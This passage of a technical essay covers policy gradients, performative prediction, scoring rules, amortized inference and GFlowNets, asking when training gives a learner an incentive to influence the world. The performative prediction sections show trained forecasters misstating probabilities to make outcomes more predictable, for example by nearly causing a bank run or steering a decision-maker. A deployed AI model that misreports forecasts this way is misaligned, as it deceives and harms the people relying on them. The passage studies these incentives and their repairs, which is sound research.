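Most methods keep only the term with Q_γ. With γ = 0.99, their estimate is very close to the true gradient. With γ = 0.5, the estimate is less than half the true gradient, but the robot still learns to steer. Below γ = 0.2, the estimate has the wrong sign and the robot learns to drive straight on. In myopic training, where γ = 0, the term with Q_γ is the action part of the gradient and the omitted term is the whole state part.

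Morimura explains that designers don't simply set γ as close to 1 as possible because Q_γ would then add up rewards over a very long stretch, most of them having little to do with the action in question, and the estimate would become noisy. His backward method avoids this trade-off, but it assumes that the program's states come from the long-run distribution, and in practice a run rarely starts there. The 2010 article reports improvements over existing methods on simple benchmark tasks, and the comparisons in the dissertation use problems with only three states, so these results don't show how well the method works in large problems.

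According to the article, most conventional algorithms "neglect (or do not explicitly make use of)" the term with the state derivative. The words in brackets cover a different case from "neglect". A method that uses γ = 0.9 for an average-reward problem neglects part of the state derivative, whereas the exact theorem of Sutton and colleagues neglects nothing, even though it doesn't use the derivative explicitly. For average reward, their Q adds up the differences between later rewards and the average reward, without discounting, and the leftover term vanishes.

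### Small steps that reuse the old states

To avoid collecting new episodes after every update, many methods take several steps on the same log, even though its states become less representative of those the current policy visits. The performance difference lemma, an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002, can be used to quantify the resulting error.

The lemma compares an old policy π with a new one π′. Define the advantage A(s,a) of an action as Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the old policy's average in that state. The difference in return is

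$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

This follows from adding up the old policy's discounted advantages along an episode of the new policy. Each advantage is, on average, the reward plus the discounted old value of the next state, minus the old value of the current state. The old values cancel from one step to the next, leaving the rewards, which add up to J(π′), minus the old value of the starting state, which is J(π).

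The advantages in this formula come from the old policy, which the program already has data on, but the states come from the new policy. Small-step methods replace the new state distribution with the old one and then limit how far the policy can move. Trust region policy optimization limits the distance between the two policies. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Jaeger and Geiger's tutorial teaches, clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities so that large changes bring no further gain in the objective.

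It would be a mistake to think that these methods leave out the state part. In the robot's original example, replacing the state distribution makes no difference, because every episode passes through the junction once and there are no other choices to make. A second choice is needed to show the error. Suppose the robot, once on the side road, searches for a parcel with probability q and earns 1 if it does, and 0 otherwise. The return is now 0.2(1−p) + pq. If p changes to p′ and q to q′, then

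$$\text{true gain}=(p'-p)(q-0.2)+p'(q'-q)$$

$$\text{gain with the old states}=(p'-p)(q-0.2)+p\,(q'-q)$$

The error is (p′−p)(q′−q), the product of the two changes. For small steps this is much smaller than either change, so the gradient at the old policy is exact. The advantage at the junction already includes the value of reaching the side road. The approximation omits only the extra benefit of both steering and searching more often.

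That benefit can be large over a big step. When p and q are both 0.1, the return is 0.19. Raising both to 0.2 increases the return by 0.01, and raising both to 1 increases it by 0.81. The estimate that uses the old states gives a gain of 0 in both cases.

The example also shows that the credit for reaching a state depends on what the current policy does there, so the gradient can at times point away from a state that the best policy would visit. With q at 0.1, the side road is worth only 0.1, less than the 0.2 the robot earns by driving straight on. The exact gradient therefore lowers p at first, even though the best policy steers and searches every time. The gradient also raises q whenever the robot reaches the side road, and once q passes 0.2, it raises p too.

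### States that another policy visited

In off-policy learning, the log's state distribution, call it d_b, comes from the behaviour policy and doesn't change with the learner's parameters. A common objective is to raise the learner's value in the states that appear in this log, the sum of d_b(s)V(s). Its gradient is

$$\sum_s d_b(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)+\sum_s d_b(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla Q(s,a)$$

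The first term is easy to estimate from a log, given a good critic. The second is hard because it requires the gradient of Q. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a formula for that gradient. The formula involves the derivative of the policy's transition matrix, so it depends on how a changed policy would move through the states. In 2012 Degris, White and Sutton proposed an off-policy actor-critic method that omits the second term.

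The method still credits an action for its long-term consequences. At the junction, it multiplies the change in action probabilities by Q, which includes the value of the road that steering leads to. The fixed state distribution in the log doesn't by itself prevent this, and the same Q-values can come from a log that never grows. The omitted term concerns how much weight to give improvements in later states, given how often the learner's own policy would now reach them.

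That weight matters when the program must use the same settings in different states. Suppose the robot can't tell the side road from the dead end, so it searches with the same probability q in both. On the side road, searching earns 1 and leaving earns 0. At the dead end, searching earns 0 and leaving earns 0.5. The learner steers with probability 0.9, but its log comes from an older policy that steered only 10% of the time.

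Under the learner's own policy, raising q gains 1 on the 90% of trips that reach the side road and loses 0.5 on the other 10%, for a slope of 0.9 − 0.05 = +0.85. In the old log the proportions are reversed, so the term that Degris, White and Sutton keep has a slope of 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35. The term they drop is +0.85, because the log also contains the junction, and raising q increases the value of being there. The full gradient of the off-policy objective is the sum of the two terms, +0.50, so the approximation has the wrong sign.

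Imani, Graves and White showed in 2018 that the approximation can lead to a worse solution. They derived an exact off-policy theorem that corrects the state weights, giving a state more weight when the learner would reach it from other states in the log. The formula again omits ∇d and relies on Q for the credit given to each action.

Dropping a term from an off-policy gradient is therefore a poor way to remove an incentive to influence the world. In the example above, the robot still gets credit for steering towards valuable states, but it learns the wrong behaviour for those states.

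### The missing discount factor

On-policy methods can also weight states wrongly, even when all their data are fresh. If the objective is the discounted return from a starting state, the policy gradient theorem has discounting in two places. Q discounts the rewards that follow each action, and d(s) discounts each visit at step t by γ^t. Most implementations discount Q but weight all visited states equally, which leaves out γ^t.

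In *Correcting Discount-factor Mismatch In On-policy Policy Gradient Methods*, Che, Vasan and Mahmood (2023) write that ignoring the discount factor when weighting states is technically incorrect and can cause degenerate learning in some environments. Multiplying each update by γ^t corrects this, but they note that few people do so and that it works badly in some tasks. One likely reason is that γ^t becomes very small. With γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 would count for less than 1% as much as one at the start, so the program would learn almost nothing from most of a long episode.

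In 2020 Nota and Thomas proved a stronger result, that the direction these methods follow is not the gradient of any objective. A program may therefore be climbing neither the discounted return nor the undiscounted one. A three-step example shows how it can get worse at both. A program can't tell the first two steps apart, so it acts with the same probability x on each. Acting at the first step earns 4, but only at the third step. Acting at the second step costs 1.5 immediately. With γ = 0.5, the slopes in x are:

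| Calculation | First action | Second action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted return | +4 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| Discounted return | +1 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Common update, without γ^t | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The best choice under either return is to act every time. The common update instead reduces x towards 0, because it discounts the delayed benefit of the first action but counts the cost of the second in full. The state part still gives the program some credit for what its first action leads to, but too little compared with the immediate cost at a later step.

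Opinions differ on how much this matters in practice. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) acknowledges that the mismatch can make performance arbitrarily poor in certain scenarios, but also notes that the correct discounted distribution is practically inaccessible and that existing corrections add considerable complexity. Practitioners have mostly kept the uncorrected update. A designer can't fully determine what a system has an incentive to do from the stated objective and its discount factor, because the credit training gives for changing the visited states also depends on how the program weights those states and how accurate its critic is.

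## Prediction when the forecast changes the outcome

Many forecasts affect the thing they forecast. A bank that estimates a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation program that lists one road as the fastest can send so many drivers onto it that the road becomes slow. The bank's forecast is partly self-fulfilling, while the navigation program's is self-defeating.

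Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) gave such cases a general mathematical treatment in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" performs an act rather than describing one (see the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026).

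Performative prediction is a good test of where an incentive to influence the world comes from, because it differs from ordinary supervised learning only in that the data depend on the model. The loss still measures how far the prediction falls from the outcome, and nobody adds a reward.

### Stable points and optimal points

Perdomo and colleagues describe this dependence with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that arises once someone deploys the model with parameters θ. In ordinary supervised learning, the map gives the same distribution for every θ. Otherwise, the parameters affect the expected loss in two places, through the data and through the predictions. Write R(θ, θ′) for the expected loss of model θ′ on the data that model θ induces:

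$$R(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta')\big]$$

A deployed model faces the data it induces itself, so its expected loss is R(θ, θ), which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk.

A good model can reasonably be defined as either stable or optimal, and neither property implies the other. A model θ_S is stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data θ_S induces, meaning that θ′ = θ_S minimizes R(θ_S, θ′). A bank with a stable model could deploy it, collect a year of repayment records, refit the model to those records and get the same model back. A model is optimal if it minimizes R(θ, θ), the loss of each model on the data that model itself induces.

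Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the bank can check a model for stability using only the data that model induced, but to check for optimality it would need to know what data every other model would have induced. They still consider optimal models more desirable in general, because such models have lower loss.

Any such problem is also a reinforcement-learning problem, in which an action deploys a model and the reward is minus the loss. In the basic version, the world has no memory, so a given model always induces the same distribution, whatever came before it. The model's entire influence shows up in the loss for the same step, which affects whether myopic training can hide the incentive.

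### The gradient has two terms

Let p_θ(z) be the probability of data point z when someone has deployed model θ. The performative risk is the sum over z of p_θ(z) times the loss, and both factors contain θ. The product rule, followed by the same log-derivative identity that gives the policy gradient, yields

$$\nabla R(\theta,\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\big]}_{\text{fixed-data term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla\ln p_\theta(z)\big]}_{\text{distribution term}}$$

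The fixed-data term is the ordinary supervised gradient, computed on the data the current model induces. The distribution term favors parameter changes that make low-loss data more common. It has the same form as a policy gradient, with the loss in place of the return.

Performative prediction has both terms of this formula, while supervised learning and reinforcement learning each have only one. In supervised learning, the data distribution p_θ doesn't change with θ, so the distribution term is zero. In a policy gradient, the return of a given episode doesn't contain θ, so the fixed-data term is zero and the distribution term is the whole gradient.

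The distribution term is harder to estimate here than in reinforcement learning. A policy gradient needs only the policy's own action probabilities, which the program can compute. In performative prediction, p_θ(z) describes how borrowers or drivers respond to a model, and the program has no formula for that. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) avoids needing the full distribution by assuming that each data point is drawn from a fixed distribution and then shifted by the model according to a known rule. The loss can then be differentiated through the shift. In a test case with normally distributed data, the variance of this estimate doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, whereas the variance of the log-derivative estimate grows with the square of that number. Subtracting a constant baseline from the loss, a standard way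 to reduce the variance of policy gradients, helps, but the log-derivative estimate still has higher variance. Both estimates require a model of how the data respond. A program that only fits its data can't compute the distribution term, so ordinary training omits it by default.

But the term comes back if a program draws its forecast at random from a distribution it controls, publishes the forecast, receives the loss and learns by policy gradient. The policy gradient multiplies the loss by the derivative of the log-probability of the published forecast, which the program can compute. If some forecasts lead to more predictable outcomes, their losses are lower and the program learns to publish them more often. The sampled losses already reflect the forecast's effect on the outcome, so no one needs to model that effect.

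The published forecast affects the outcome that determines its loss, so the benefit of influencing that outcome is immediate. Myopic training therefore wouldn't hide this incentive, although it could for Krueger and colleagues' recommender.

### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of model with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature x is +1 or −1, and the outcome y is 1 with probability

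$$P(y=1\mid x)=\tfrac12+\mu x+\varepsilon\theta x$$

The forecast is 1/2 + θx, and the loss is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The number μ is how informative the feature would be if forecasts had no effect, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Using the split of the squared loss into inaccuracy and outcome variance, the expected loss is

$$R(\theta,\theta)=\underbrace{(\theta-\mu-\varepsilon\theta)^2}_{\text{inaccuracy}}+\underbrace{\tfrac14-(\mu+\varepsilon\theta)^2}_{\text{variance of the outcome}}$$

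and its gradient is

$$\nabla R(\theta,\theta)=\underbrace{2\big[(1-\varepsilon)\theta-\mu\big]}_{\text{fixed-data term}}\;\underbrace{-\,2\varepsilon\theta}_{\text{distribution term}}$$

The fixed-data term is zero at the stable point, θ = μ/(1−ε), and the full gradient is zero at the optimal point, θ = μ/(1−2ε). The two points are the same only if ε is zero. For μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the values for x = +1 are as follows.

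| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Forecast | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| True probability | 0.625 | 0.633 |
| Inaccuracy | 0 | 0.0011 |
| Variance of the outcome | 0.2344 | 0.2322 |
| Expected loss | 0.2344 | 0.2333 |
| Fixed-data term | 0 | +0.067 |
| Distribution term | −0.05 | −0.067 |

The stable model's forecast is exactly right. The optimal model overstates the probability by more than three points, which adds 0.0011 to its loss. But the overstatement also pushes the true probability further from one half, which lowers the outcome's variance by about 0.0022 and so makes it easier to predict. For x = −1, the optimal model understates the probability, forecasting 0.333 when the true value is 0.367. If x marked two groups of people, the optimal model would exaggerate the difference between them and thereby widen the real difference from 25 points to nearly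 27.

The gain here is tiny, but it grows as the forecast has more influence on the outcome. With ε = 0.39, the optimal model forecasts 95% for an event that then has a 78% probability, while the stable model forecasts 66%, which matches the probability its forecast produces. The direction of the error depends on the sign of ε. With ε = −0.2, a higher forecast makes the event less likely, and the optimal model forecasts 57% when the true probability is 59%. In both cases, the forecast error moves the event's probability further from 50%.

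In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the coin example has an incentive to misstate the probability whenever ε isn't zero. Training reveals this incentive only when the gradient includes the distribution term.

### Retraining and stop-gradients

Companies usually respond to shifting data by refitting their models. Perdomo and colleagues study this as repeated risk minimization, in which each new model minimizes the loss on the data that the previous model induced. In the coin example, retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. Starting from θ = 0, successive rounds give 0.1, 0.12, 0.124 and 0.1248, and the gap to the stable point of 0.125 shrinks to a fifth of its size each round. Retraining never reaches the optimal point, because each round treats the latest data as fixed.

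Gradient steps that use only the fixed-data term also lead to the stable point. Training on logged data uses only this term automatically, because the log enters the calculation as constants. If the program can differentiate through the forecast's influence on the outcome, for example because it trains inside a simulator of drivers' reactions, the designer has to add a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the outcome as a constant when computing the gradient.

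Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does under conditions on three quantities. The first is ε, now meaning the largest distance that the data distribution moves per unit change in the parameters. They measure the distance by how much probability has to move and how far. Write s for the most that the loss gradient changes per unit change in the data or the parameters, and c for the least curvature of the loss. A change in the model moves the data by at most ε per unit, the moved data change the gradient by at most s per unit, and the curvature limits how far the minimum moves in response. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

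$$\rho=\frac{\varepsilon s}{c}$$

If ρ is below 1, retraining converges to the only stable point. Under a related condition, the stable and optimal points are at most 2Lε/c apart, where L is how fast the loss changes with the data.

These conditions are hard to relax. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ for some ε > 0. The loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature. If θ starts positive, the outcome is positive and retraining picks θ = −1. The outcome is then negative and retraining picks θ = +1. Retraining alternates between these two values forever, however small ε is. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. No forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1.

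A tiny change in a prediction can change the outcome a lot. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating fell just below a cutoff were more likely to graduate than those just above it. Schools often give extra help to students below such a cutoff.

Gradient methods have a similar limit. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) shows that gradient steps on fresh data converge when ρ is below 1 and can fail to converge when it is 1 or more. The paper also compares deploying a new model after every data point with collecting more data between deployments. In its experiments, frequent deployment generally works better when the model's influence on the data is weak, and waiting works better when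 it is strong. The paper describes these methods as similar to policy gradients. They are similar in that the data come from the model currently in use, but the updates contain no distribution term, so they don't account for the model's effect on the data. The data depend on the learner just as much as in reinforcement learning, but the learner is still trained to forecast accurately.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable point is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient method. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the parameters.

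Farina and Perdomo get around the difficulty by allowing a mixture of models, from which the deployer picks one at random. They use no-regret algorithms, a standard family of methods for learning from data that arrive in sequence. Regret is the total loss of the models the algorithm used, minus the total loss the best single model would have had on the same data. A no-regret algorithm makes the average regret shrink towards zero. They proved that, for any distribution map, picking uniformly among all the models such an algorithm deployed is stable to within the average regret. This holds because regret and stability are both defined by comparing the deployed models with an alternative on the data that actually arose, rather than on the data the alternative would have induced.

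The result is weaker than it may sound, because stability in a mixture guarantees only that retraining doesn't go on forever. In the example with the jump at one half, suppose a program forecasts 0.51 half the time and 0.49 the other half, so the outcomes 0 and 1 occur equally often. Its average loss is 0.26, and the best single forecast for those outcomes, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25, so the mixture is stable to within about 0.01. But every forecast is off by about half, and anyone who knew how the program's forecasts affected the outcome could predict the outcome perfectly.

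No-regret methods can also need many deployments, which are often harder to obtain than data. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, also from 2026, Farina and Perdomo give a method for convex losses that finds a mixture of models stable to within δ after roughly d·ln(1/δ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. Each deployment lets the method discard part of the remaining parameter space, so going from an error of 0.01 to 0.0001 only about doubles the number of deployments. They prove that no method can do much better at high accuracy. They also show that if ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model. No earlier method had a guarantee with limited data for ρ = 1.

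### Why strictly proper losses lose their guarantee

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits other strictly proper losses, including the logarithmic loss usually used to train language models, in the same way as the coin's squared loss. Each has one term for inaccuracy and another for entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is even to someone who knows the true distribution. For the squared loss, the entropy is the variance of the outcome. A forecaster that can affect the outcome can lower its loss by reducing the entropy.

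The effect can be very large even when only one forecast is accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper loss, there are cases in which the only accurate forecast doesn't have the lowest expected loss. The proof starts from a world in which every forecast makes itself true, where some forecasts have a lower expected loss than others because they lead to more certain outcomes. It then weakens the influence slightly, so that only one forecast is still accurate, but a forecast that leads to a more certain outcome still has a lower expected loss.

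For example, suppose the true probability is q = 0.9p + 0.06 when the forecast is p. Only a forecast of 0.6 is accurate, and its expected squared loss is 0.24. A forecast of 1 leads to a true probability of 0.96 and an expected loss of 0.04. Here ρ is 0.9, so retraining converges to the accurate forecast of 0.6, which is far from the optimal forecast of 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues also show that such cases are typical. If the world's response to forecasts is a smooth function drawn at random from a broad class, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between the extremes is both accurate and optimal. This is because the fixed-data term of the score's gradient is zero at an accurate forecast, so the forecast can be optimal only if the distribution term happens to be zero too. For the squared loss, the gap between the optimal forecast and the truth is at most the strength of the influence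 times the forecast's distance from an even split. In the coin example this limit is 0.2 × 0.167 = 0.033, which equals the error. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes, and the optimal forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities. These toy problems show how large the errors can be for a given influence, but not how much influence real forecasts have.

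Influence and credit together don't always produce an incentive to misreport. In an example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a program predicts the duration of a trip, and a long forecast puts drivers off, which makes the trip shorter. Suppose the trip usually takes 30 minutes, rain adds 12, and each minute forecast above 30 shortens the real trip by half a minute. On a rainy day, a forecast of 38 minutes comes true, because 30 + 12 − 4 = 38. The stable model is also optimal here because the forecast changes how long the trip takes but not how predictable its duration is, so the program can't gain anything by being wrong. The form of the loss therefore still matters, because it determines which changes to the world lower the loss. A strictly proper loss gives a forecaster a reason to prefer predictable trips, but not shorter ones.

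### Repairs

One possible fix is to choose the loss more carefully. For yes-or-no outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the strength of the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit, some proper scoring rule makes the optimal forecast as accurate as desired. But the rule has to penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and this imbalance grows exponentially with the required accuracy. A person paid under such a rule might lose millions for a small error near two thirds and a few cents for the same error near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this for every influence of a given strength. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model that includes audits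 of the forecaster.

Another solution is to forecast the outcome separately for each possible action. Suppose a government introduces social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. Any single forecast is then wrong, but "few infections with distancing, many without" is correct whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action.

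Even with conditional forecasts, the forecaster can have an incentive to steer the decision. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker picks whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. Action A succeeds half the time and action B a quarter of the time. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the decision-maker picks A, and the expected squared loss is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the decision-maker picks B. This halves the chance of success but lowers the expected loss to about 0.19, because B's result is easier to predict. No one tries A, so its false forecast is never scored.

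Boeken and colleagues' most direct solution is to remove the entropy from the score. After one forecast f, the person scoring it collects n outcomes, computes the observed frequency p̂, and uses

$$(\hat p-f)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

The average of this score is exactly (q−f)², where f is the forecast and q is the true probability of the outcome under that forecast, so the score no longer improves when the outcome is more predictable. The method needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast. This requirement is reasonable for trip times or loan defaults, but not for an election or a war, which happens only once.

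The third option keeps the loss unchanged and drops the distribution term. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend choosing a forecast with the true distribution held fixed, then repeating the process, as retraining does. With a strictly proper loss, a forecast is stable exactly when it is accurate.

### Several stable points

Dropping the distribution term removes the credit for steering, but the forecast still affects the world, and there may be several accurate forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose program publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw their money if they expect a run, and the true probability is

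$$q(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each lead to a true probability equal to the forecast. Retraining will not settle at 60%, because it magnifies small differences from that point. A forecast of 55% leads to a true probability of 53.8%, each later forecast is lower, and the program ends up at 10%. If it starts at 65%, it ends up at 90%. A program first trained on records from a calm year could therefore keep the chance of a run at 10%, while the same program first trained on records from a panic could raise it to 90%. The expected squared loss is 0.09 in both cases, so it gives no reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

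The training rule matters as much as the starting point. The table shows where three rules lead if each starts from a forecast of 55% and takes small steps.

| Training rule | Final forecast | True probability of a run | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, without the distribution term | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Inaccuracy (p−q)² alone, with the full gradient | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
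| Squared loss, with the full gradient | 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

When training fully accounts for the forecast's influence on the outcome, the program forecasts that a run is certain and very nearly causes one, because a near-certain run is the most predictable outcome. Of the three results, this is the worst for the bank's customers and gives the program its lowest loss. Removing the entropy from the loss gives an accurate forecast, but the training rule still uses the forecast's effect on the outcome to find it, and the rule settles at a point that retraining would move away from.

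The rule without the distribution term doesn't favor the more predictable outcome, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that it could be safer for this reason. Which stable point it reaches depends on facts such as the starting forecast, and the program doesn't optimize that choice for any goal. This is an advantage over the rule that predicts and causes a near-certain run. But the forecast still affects the outcome, so whoever sets the starting forecast, or chooses among several finished models, can still decide whether the bank fails.

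The update dynamics may also never settle on a stable point. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several learners that predict the same outcome, each affecting the data the others see. With small enough update steps, the learners converge to a stable point, but with larger steps their forecasts can become unstable and eventually chaotic. The learners can therefore keep changing the outcome indefinitely, even though none of them is rewarded for changing it.

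## Learner-dependent data with no influence on the outside world

In the examples so far, a forecast could start a bank run and a robot's steering could take it down a different road. Many other learners also generate their own training data, but the data are guesses, sentences or simulated moves that need not affect anything outside the computer. If policy-dependent data were enough to give a learner an incentive to influence the world, these learners would have one too.

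### Guessing a hidden cause

Suppose a boiler won't start. In 25% of such breakdowns the pump is broken. A warning light comes on in 90% of the cases with a broken pump and in 10% of the others. If the light is on, the probability of a broken pump is 0.225/(0.225 + 0.075), or 75%. This is the posterior, the probability of a cause given the evidence.

Exact posteriors are slow to compute for complicated models, so statisticians train neural networks to approximate them. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, review these methods, which are called amortized because one costly training run pays for many quick answers later. The two main objectives both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Write u for the cause, z for the evidence, p for the true probabilities and q for the network's.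 The forward version is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,z)\sim p}\left[\ln\frac{p(u\mid z)}{q_\theta(u\mid z)}\right]$$

and the reverse version is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{u\sim q_\theta(\cdot\mid z)}\left[\ln\frac{q_\theta(u\mid z)}{p(u\mid z)}\right]$$

In the forward version, a simulator draws a cause, then draws evidence that fits it, and the network learns to give that cause a high probability. The simulated data don't depend on the network. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference* (2024) notes that the gradient therefore doesn't have to pass through the sampling. *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025) points out that some related methods are exceptions because they change the simulator's prior during training.

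In the reverse version, the network samples the causes itself, and the program scores how well each one explains the evidence. The data now depend on the learner, and training takes that dependence into account. The fixed-data term averages to zero because the network's probabilities always sum to 1, so the whole gradient is the distribution term, as in a policy gradient.

The two versions still have the same answer. For the boiler with its light on, the slope below is the change in the divergence per unit increase in the network's estimate.

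| Estimate that the pump is broken | Forward KL | Slope | Reverse KL | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.131 | −1.00 | 0.144 | −1.10 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.092 | +1.67 | 0.072 | +1.10 |

Zammit-Mangion and colleagues explain that each divergence is zero only when the network's distribution equals the posterior. Sampling from the network doesn't change the posterior, because guessing "pump" more often doesn't make pumps fail more often. In the newspaper example, by contrast, forecasting a higher probability of a bank run made a run more likely.

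The sampling does matter when the network can't represent the posterior. Suppose that for another boiler the posterior is 49% for a broken pump alone, 49% for a broken valve alone, and 1% each for both and neither. A network that has to give the two parts independent probabilities can't express "exactly one part is broken". Minimizing forward KL sets both probabilities to 50%, so half of the network's guesses are "both" or "neither". Minimizing reverse KL sets one to 97.6% and the other to 2.4%, so about 95% of the guesses are the same single part, and which part depends on where training starts.

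Reverse KL therefore rewards the network for staying where it can match the posterior well. Similarly, the recommender of Krueger and colleagues can improve its score by losing users who are hard to predict. Those users actually leave, whereas the valve is just as likely to be broken after the network's outputs stop including it.

A flexible network can have the same problem. In *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025), extra capacity improved results substantially with forward KL but only marginally with reverse KL. The suggested reason is that reverse KL settles on one peak of the posterior even when the network could represent several. Training may therefore miss the true posterior even though it is the only minimum of reverse KL.

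### Flow networks and the choice of sampler

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) build objects such as molecules one piece at a time. They are trained to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward, so an object with reward 3 should come up three times as often as one with reward 1.

*Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced a widely used loss for this. Let τ be the sequence of steps that builds object x, P_F(τ) the probability that the network takes those steps, R(x) the reward, and Z a learned number that should end up equal to the sum of all rewards. Several sequences can build the same object, so the loss also uses P_B, the share of x's probability assigned to each sequence:

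$$L(\tau)=\left(\ln\frac{Z\,P_F(\tau)}{R(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x)}\right)^2$$

If this loss is zero for every sequence, the network produces objects in the right proportions. The training sequences can come from any sampler that gives every sequence some chance of being drawn (full support), because the expected loss is then an average of squares with positive weights, which is zero only if every square is zero. *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability* (2022) notes that the network can therefore be trained from a fixed log. In practice, the sequences usually come from the current network, with some random exploration mixed in.

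Each update usually treats learner-dependent samples as fixed data. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) derives the full gradient without this assumption. As in performative prediction, the gradient has one term that treats the data as fixed and another that accounts for how the data distribution changes with the learner's parameters.

The two objects have rewards 3 and 1, and there is only one way to build each. The network builds the first with probability p, which should be 0.75. If p is 0.98 and Z is fixed at 3, the fixed-data term is +5.59, so gradient descent on this term alone would correctly lower p. The distribution term is −7.92, because the second object has a large error and building it less often reduces the average loss. The two terms sum to −2.33, so descent on the full gradient raises p. As p approaches 1, the expected loss falls to zero,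 even though the network then builds only the first object.

A network that follows the full gradient can therefore fail at its task by avoiding its own mistakes. The incentive to change the data shows up in training, but the network can change only its own samples.

When the samples come from the network alone, the usual update is also exactly twice the gradient of a reverse KL divergence, a result that Dall'Antonia and colleagues take from earlier work. In the example, the reverse KL gradient is +2.79, half of +5.59. The same update can therefore be derived from one loss by treating the samples as fixed, or from another by accounting for how the network changes them. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) extends this result to a wider family of divergences. When an update can be described in both ways, asking whether the gradient passes through the sampling is informative only if one also asks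 what the samples can affect.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues also reverse the sign of the distribution term for sequences that the network builds too rarely, which makes those sequences more common in training. On one test with a ring-shaped target, the final error (the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.110, compared with 0.639 for the standard update. The tests were small, with four runs per method. Reversing the sign for every sequence can make training settle on the wrong distribution.

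### An expert who labels the learner's states

Barto and Dietterich's car, trained to copy an expert driver, fails when a small error takes it somewhere the expert never went. Ross and colleagues' method DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) addresses this by letting the learner determine which states enter the data. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), the first round trains on the expert's own driving. In each later round, the current policy drives, the expert records the right action for every state the car reached, and the next policy trains on the data from all rounds. The expert can also do some of the driving early on, because the first policies make many mistakes and reach states that a better policy wouldn't.

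*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the method as a reduction of imitation to supervised learning with interaction. The learner affects which states the expert labels, but not the correct label for each state. If a car drives off the road, it produces data about off-road states, but the correct action there is still to steer back. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the same account of the loop and treats it as behavioural cloning with interactive data collection.

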